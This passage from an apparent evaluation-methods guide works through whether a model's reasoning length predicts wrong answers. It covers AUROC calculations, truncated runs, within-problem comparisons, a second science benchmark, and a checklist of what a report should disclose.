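Reasoning length predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 across all runs, but only 0.70 among the 880 that finished. The difference comes from the 120 runs that reached the length limit, which make up 40% of the 300 wrong answers. These runs are all longer than any correct run, so the overall AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.82.

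The evaluator continues the 120 runs from their saved text with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Sixty reach the right answer. The other 60 end in a wrong answer or get stuck in a loop. There are now 760 right runs and 240 wrong ones. In the next table, "short" means that a run finished within the original 16,000 tokens:

| Wrong runs | Right runs | Pairs | Pairs in which the wrong run is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
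| 180 short | 700 short | 126,000 | 88,200 |
| 60 long | 700 short | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| 180 short | 60 long | 10,800 | 0 |
| 60 long | 60 long | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| All 240 | All 760 | 182,400 | 132,000 |

The AUROC is 132,000/182,400, or 0.72, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.78. The evaluator calculates the interval by resampling whole problems, because ten runs of the same problem aren't independent. Length passes the test on this benchmark, but by a much smaller margin than the first result suggested.

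Next, the evaluator compares runs of the same problem. Forty problems have both right and wrong runs, and the average AUROC within them is 0.53, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.60. Length evidently tracks how hard a problem is rather than whether a particular run is wrong. The pooled AUROC couldn't have shown this, because very few of its pairs compare runs of the same problem. Ten runs of one problem produce at most 25 pairs of a right and a wrong run, so the 40 problems account for at most 1,000 of the 182,400 pairs. Length can still be used as planned, because the person will be checking answers to different problems.

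The published difficulty level of each problem has an AUROC of 0.69 alone and 0.74 combined with length. Most of the predictive information in length was therefore available before the model wrote anything.

The second benchmark has 150 science questions with four options each. The model gets 55% of its answers right, and the 64,000-token limit cuts off almost no runs. The AUROC is 0.56, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.62. Guessing can't be the main reason the AUROC is so low, because even with lucky guesses it could reach 0.86 at this accuracy.

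Length has failed the evaluator's test, which required success on both benchmarks. Length may still work for mathematics, but the evaluator thought of this narrower claim after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new mathematics problems before the evaluator reports it. Passing that test would justify using length to choose which problems to check, but not to decide which of ten answers to trust or whether the model is careless.

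### What to disclose

A report that draws a conclusion from reasoning length or the reasoning-on rate should include:

- the planned inference and threshold, when the evaluator fixed them, and any predictions that failed
- the model version, provider, harness, prompt language, reasoning mode and effort setting
- what counted as reasoning, and whether the token counts came from visible text or from the provider
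- the number of runs with reasoning and the total number of runs, for each condition
- the token limit, the truncation rate for each model, dataset and condition, and how the harness scored cut-off runs
- the mean and median reasoning length, with and without the responses that contained no reasoning
- the AUROC for pooled runs and for runs of the same problem, with confidence intervals
- the results of simpler predictors, and of every benchmark the evaluator tried
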